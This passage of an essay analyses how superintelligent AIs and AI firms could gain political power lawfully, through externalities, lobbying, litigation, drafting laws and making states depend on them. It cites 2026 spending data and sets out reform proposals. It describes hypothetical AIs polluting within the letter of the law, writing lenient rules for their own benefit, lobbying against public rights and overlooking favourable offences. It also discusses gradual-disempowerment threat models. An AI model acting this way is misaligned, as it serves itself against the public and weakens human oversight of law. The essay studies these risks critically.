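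The split leaves people as well off as they would be without the superintelligences, because the model includes no land or energy for the two groups to compete for. People do worse in the acre example because the machines bid for the land on which people's food grows.

### Harms without a price

A person who never trades with an AI could still breathe its pollution. Economists call this harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the exchange. It violates the theorem's condition that everything people care about has a price.

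Competition can worsen harms to people outside a transaction. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $5 in a dirty data centre that does $2 of damage to its neighbours' health, and $5.50 in a clean one. The dirty work costs $7 when the damage is included, but customers pay only for the work, so the dirty firm can charge $5 and take the clean firm's customers. A tax of $2 an hour on dirty work would raise the dirty firm's cost to $7, and customers would choose the clean firm. Economists call this a Pigou tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes in the 1920s.

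Private bargaining rarely solves the problem when there are many polluters. *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities* (Hammond, 1994) studies harms over which each individual has negligible control. The market outcome is then efficient only in the sense that no finite group in a very large population could do better by rearranging things among themselves. No such group can noticeably change total pollution, so each takes it as given.

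A regulator can set the right tax only if it knows about the damage. It took decades to establish the harm from leaded petrol, and a superintelligence could introduce new materials and processes much faster. In the same online discussion, Byrnes imagines AIs creating exotic forms of lethal pollution while following the letter of existing law. If owners were liable for any harm their AIs caused, including unforeseen kinds, they would have a reason to test first. But a company can't pay out more than its assets are worth, and compensation doesn't help people who have already died.

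Byrnes's other example is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, dense enough to block the light reaching Earth. The AIs that built it might buy every part at a fair price and take nothing that anyone legally owned, since nobody owns sunlight on its way to Earth. If people had a legal right to that light, the AIs would have to buy it from them or leave gaps in the swarm. Legislators would have to create that right, and a way to enforce it, before the collectors were in place.

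## How wealth earned lawfully can change the law

The AIs building the Dyson swarm could spend some of their profits persuading legislators not to give people a right to sunlight. Companies can lobby, donate, sue or relocate until they get a law they prefer, and most of this is legal. The competition argument leaves this option out because it assumes that an AI can only obey the law or break it.

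### When a new law pays better than a better product

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can subsidize them, keep out newcomers, restrict rival products, and fix prices. He tested this partly with the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, but trucks threatened them mainly over short distances. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where rail journeys were longer and where more farmers owned trucks.

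To see why a firm might prefer a new law to a better product, return to the market in which customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P. The leading AI firm, with a unit cost of 1, earns 810 by charging 10, its rival's cost. Research that halved the leader's cost would add 45 to its profit. A licensing rule that the rival could not satisfy would let the leader charge 50.50 and earn about 2,450, which is 1,640 more. If research and lobbying each cost 40, research brings a net gain of 5. Lobbying brings an expected gain of

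p × 1,640 − 40,

where p is the chance that it succeeds. Lobbying is therefore the better investment whenever p is above about 2.7 percent.

The rule would cost customers about 2,825, which is more than the leader would gain, so they could outbid it if they acted together. Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups seldom do. If there are 1,000 customers, each loses less than 3, and anyone who pays for a campaign against the rule shares the benefit with 999 others who may have paid nothing, whereas the leader keeps its whole gain. The rival may not help the customers, because it has no profit to defend unless it expects to catch up.

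More closely matched rivals would compete harder, but they might do so by lobbying rather than by offering customers better terms. Suppose two firms, each with a unit cost of 1, compete for an exclusive licence worth 2,450, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending. If one firm spends x and the other spends y, the first firm's expected gain is 2,450x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium, each firm spends a quarter of the licence's value, or about 613, and customers face a monopoly whichever firm wins.

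A law can be worth far more to companies than the lobbying for it costs. In 2004, Congress temporarily cut the tax on profits that companies brought home from abroad. Researchers at the University of Kansas estimated that firms that had lobbied for the cut saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Because this lobbying succeeded, the figure is a poor guide to the average return. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites a projection that exempting data centres from sales tax will cost Texas nearly $3.3 billion. If lobbying made the exemption one percentage point more likely to survive, the lobbying would be worth about $33 million to the companies that use the exemption.

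### Courts, borders and expert advice

Companies can also change the law by going to court. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a litigant with many similar cases can settle the ones it might lose and fight the ones likely to set a useful precedent. Someone who sues once usually cares only about that case. An AI firm that faced 100 similar claims could settle the ten strongest, and judges would rule only on the rest.

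In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that companies may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. An AI that ran a company could presumably use the company's right without having any political rights of its own.

Companies can also change the law by threatening to move. In March 2025, Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. Several companies had left or threatened to leave. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how an AI company could put its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it. A subsidiary that earned $100 million and paid $90 million in such fees would owe local tax on only $10 million. But the company's data centres are harder to move,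 and a government can still tax, inspect or shut down the ones on its territory.

Regulators also depend on companies for information. An official deciding whether a new chemical process is safe may have little evidence except the manufacturer's tests. Officials regulating a superintelligence might need its help with far more than working out its costs.

### AIs that write the law

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) expects AIs to be subjects, users and makers of law. They will be subjects in practice, even if courts do not recognise them as legal persons, because their actions will either comply with the law or break it. They will use the law, for example, when an AI working for a start-up signs a contract to buy data and sues if the data never arrives. They will make law by drafting statutes, interpreting them and deciding whom to prosecute.

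Some lawmakers and judges already use AI in their work. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. Some American federal judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions.

An AI that helps write the rules it must follow has a conflict of interest. Kolt gives the example of an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations so that it can trade more freely. He also points to the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour, which lists several Claude models among its authors. Anthropic invited the models to help because their help was useful; they did not scheme to get the role. The constitution is not a law, but a government could invite an AI to help write laws for the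 same reason.

Competition among AI developers could reduce this danger, because one model could check another's drafts. But Kolt expects a few models to do most legal work. The same model might then draft a statute, advise the judge who interprets it and help the agency that enforces it. Any bias in that model would affect all three.

AI could also make the law harder to reform. Today, police and regulators miss many offences, which leaves people some room to defy a bad law while they campaign against it. Kolt worries that AIs could detect and punish every offence, so people challenging a law might face penalties before they could make their case. A developer might also direct its enforcement agents to overlook offences that helped its business.

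Kolt favours training AIs to treat the law as binding even when nobody would punish them for breaking it. This would protect people from crime, but an AI that respected the law could still campaign to change it, as law-abiding citizens do. Kolt acknowledges that the approach becomes circular if AIs also write much of the law, because their obedience would then protect people less.

### Becoming indispensable to the state

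Carvalho describes a worst case, rather than a forecast, in which AI companies gain political power by making governments depend on them. In this scenario, competition with China and the need for economic growth lead the US government to exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy and data. It then funds the leading developers, limits competition among them and protects their models from theft, until the companies and the security agencies are hard to separate. Cheap capital and light regulation help the companies buy up suppliers of energy and chips, and then much of the rest of the economy.

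Automation reduces income tax revenue just as more people need support. The government has to negotiate with the AI companies for new revenue, which gives the companies a say in how it spends the money. The companies can also punish a critic by secretly giving them a worse model, which would be hard to prove.

Much of this depends on advanced AI staying expensive. If anyone could run a comparable model cheaply, no company could threaten to cut off a government or a critic. Carvalho thought such cheap access had become more likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025. Competition can therefore limit a company's political power as well as its prices, since a government with five good suppliers can prosecute one and still buy from the others.

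Carvalho sees a more fundamental problem that would remain even if AI were cheap. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave workers votes and welfare partly because strikes and riots could stop production. Owners who could run everything with machines would lose that reason to share. A rich family might even convert its car factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house. Without sales or wages, the government would have little to tax.

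### When a state stops needing its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without any coup or crime. Governments respond to people partly because people do the work and pay the taxes. Once AIs produce most of the wealth, a government loses much less by neglecting people.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and neglecting its schools would eventually cut wages by a fifth. It would then lose 16% of its revenue. If the schools cost 10% of revenue, even a purely selfish government would keep funding them. If only 5% of its revenue came from wages, neglecting the schools would lose it just 1%, and it would keep funding them only if officials cared about the pupils or feared the voters.

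Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but steadily lose influence, and a booming economy may hide the loss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs have outbid them for land and energy. The first could lead to the second, because people who had lost their influence while comfortable would find it hard to win protection later.

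*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with states that depend on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman provide generous benefits, so most people there do not live in abject poverty. But voters in these countries cannot replace their rulers, so the benefits depend on the rulers' willingness to keep paying. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its government still answers to voters. Democratic institutions may therefore survive a change in the source of government revenue if they are already strong when it happens.

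Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes people's position worse but leave out feedback that slows the decline, such as resistance. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence will organise, and the conflict could change whether and how governments use AI. This is a good objection to any claim that decline is inevitable, but resistance may work less well once nobody needs the protesters' labour. Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped them suppress the unrest.

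### A trading company that came to govern

The English East India Company is an example of a firm that acquired political power. Elizabeth I gave it a charter in 1600 and a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the Company had spent at least £80,000 in one year to protect its privileges, much of it apparently on bribes. In 1698, Parliament allowed a rival company to enter the trade in return for a £2 million loan to the government. The two companies had fully merged by 1709, ending the competition between them.

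In 1717, the Mughal emperor exempted the Company from customs duties in Bengal, which gave it an advantage over local merchants. Its employees abused the exemption for their own trade, and it fortified its base at Calcutta without permission. Both contributed to a war with Bengal's ruler. The Company conspired with one of his commanders and with local bankers, and its army defeated him at Plassey in 1757. It won another victory in 1764, and a year later the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By the early 1800s, it had about 200,000 soldiers.

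The Company needed Bengal's taxpayers, but it kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed a large part of the population. It collected more in 1771 than in 1768. A ruler's dependence on taxes may therefore protect taxpayers less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

The comparison with a law-abiding AI fails in several ways. The Company conquered Bengal by force, so its history does not show that lawful trade alone leads to political rule. It had a legal monopoly from the start, and it expanded while the Mughal empire was breaking up. It also remained subject to a stronger state. When it ran short of money in 1772, it had to borrow from the British government, which began to supervise it in 1773. Parliament later ended its trading monopoly, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. A company run by a superintelligence might face no state strong enough to do this.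 It also might not need the local soldiers and taxpayers that the Company depended on to rule.

### What AI companies spent in 2026

AI companies already spend heavily on politics. The advocacy group Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to political groups before the midterm elections (*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

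These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They belong to two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

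Lobbying has grown as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

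These amounts are small for such valuable companies. A company worth $1 trillion could spend a thousandth of its value on politics, or $1 billion, which is more than five times the $180 million.

### Do rivals, voters and courts protect the rules?

The elections went badly for the AI industry. The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's main AI safety law, was a candidate. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October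 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The votes took place across ten states, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes them to concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. These votes look like the resistance that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios.

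The AI networks may have been seeking goodwill as much as victories. A week before the elections, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's general-election money went mostly to safe seats, where donations cannot change the result but may make the winner more willing to listen to the donor.

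The industry also finds it unusually hard to win support for data centres because people can see them and fear higher electricity bills. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business influence is strongest on issues that few voters follow. A technical change to liability rules might be worth more to an AI firm than a new data centre, yet it would never appear on a ballot. A superintelligence might be very good at keeping such changes too technical to attract voters' attention.

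Research on lobbying offers some reassurance. Five political scientists, led by Frank Baumgartner, followed 98 issues in Washington and reported in 2009 that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win, mainly because existing policy usually stayed in place. That tendency protects existing rules, but it also helps an AI company that wants to prevent new ones, and most of the rules people might want for a new technology do not exist yet.

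Rival companies do oppose one another, as they did in the New York primary, but they have little reason to when a law would help them both. Two developers that disagree about safety testing may both want cheap electricity, lower taxes and protection from lawsuits.

Courts can stop a company even when legislators support it, as in Google's loss over its search monopoly. Judges can also strike down laws that exceed a legislature's powers. But defeat in court can lead to more lobbying. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 after major legal defeats, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

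### Proposals to protect the rules

Campaign Legal Center wants political groups to disclose more about their donors and stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs act independently of candidates. It also wants to end unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires, which would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment. These reforms would limit money more than other kinds of influence, so an AI could still influence legislators without donating anything, for example by writing them excellent briefings.

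Another option is Gans's proposal to bar AIs from owning physical things, which would reduce the wealth they could spend on politics themselves. Kolt warns that giving AIs broad legal rights could let them shape the law as corporations have done, sometimes against the public interest. An ownership ban would still let people spend the profits from their AIs on politics.

Carvalho would return antitrust policy to its original purpose of limiting concentrated power. Regulators would look at who controls each company as well as its market share. For example, someone with 51 percent of a $100 billion company could use it to buy 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each. Each of those could then buy 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. That person would control companies worth $300 billion but be entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits. If the companies were in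 different industries, regulators who looked only at market share might find nothing wrong.

Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. These legislators would have no campaigns for a company to fund. But a company could still lobby them, and they would have less experience and might rely more heavily on an AI's advice. Carvalho accepts that choosing legislators by lot would reduce expertise and accountability. He thinks the loss of expertise would matter less when AI can supply it, but that depends on the AI being trustworthy.

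His third proposal is for democratic countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that no foreign company could threaten to cut them off. This would add suppliers and make each government less dependent on any one of them, but a government could still become dependent on its own national AI company.

Capital taxes could slow the concentration of wealth, at the economic cost that Albrecht describes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for taxing AI use early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But such a tax could make AI companies the state's main source of revenue and give them the bargaining power that Carvalho fears. A government could instead pay the proceeds to residents and then tax residents to fund its services, so that it would still need their money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil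 fund since 1982, but since 2016 politicians have usually set the dividend below what the original formula would give.
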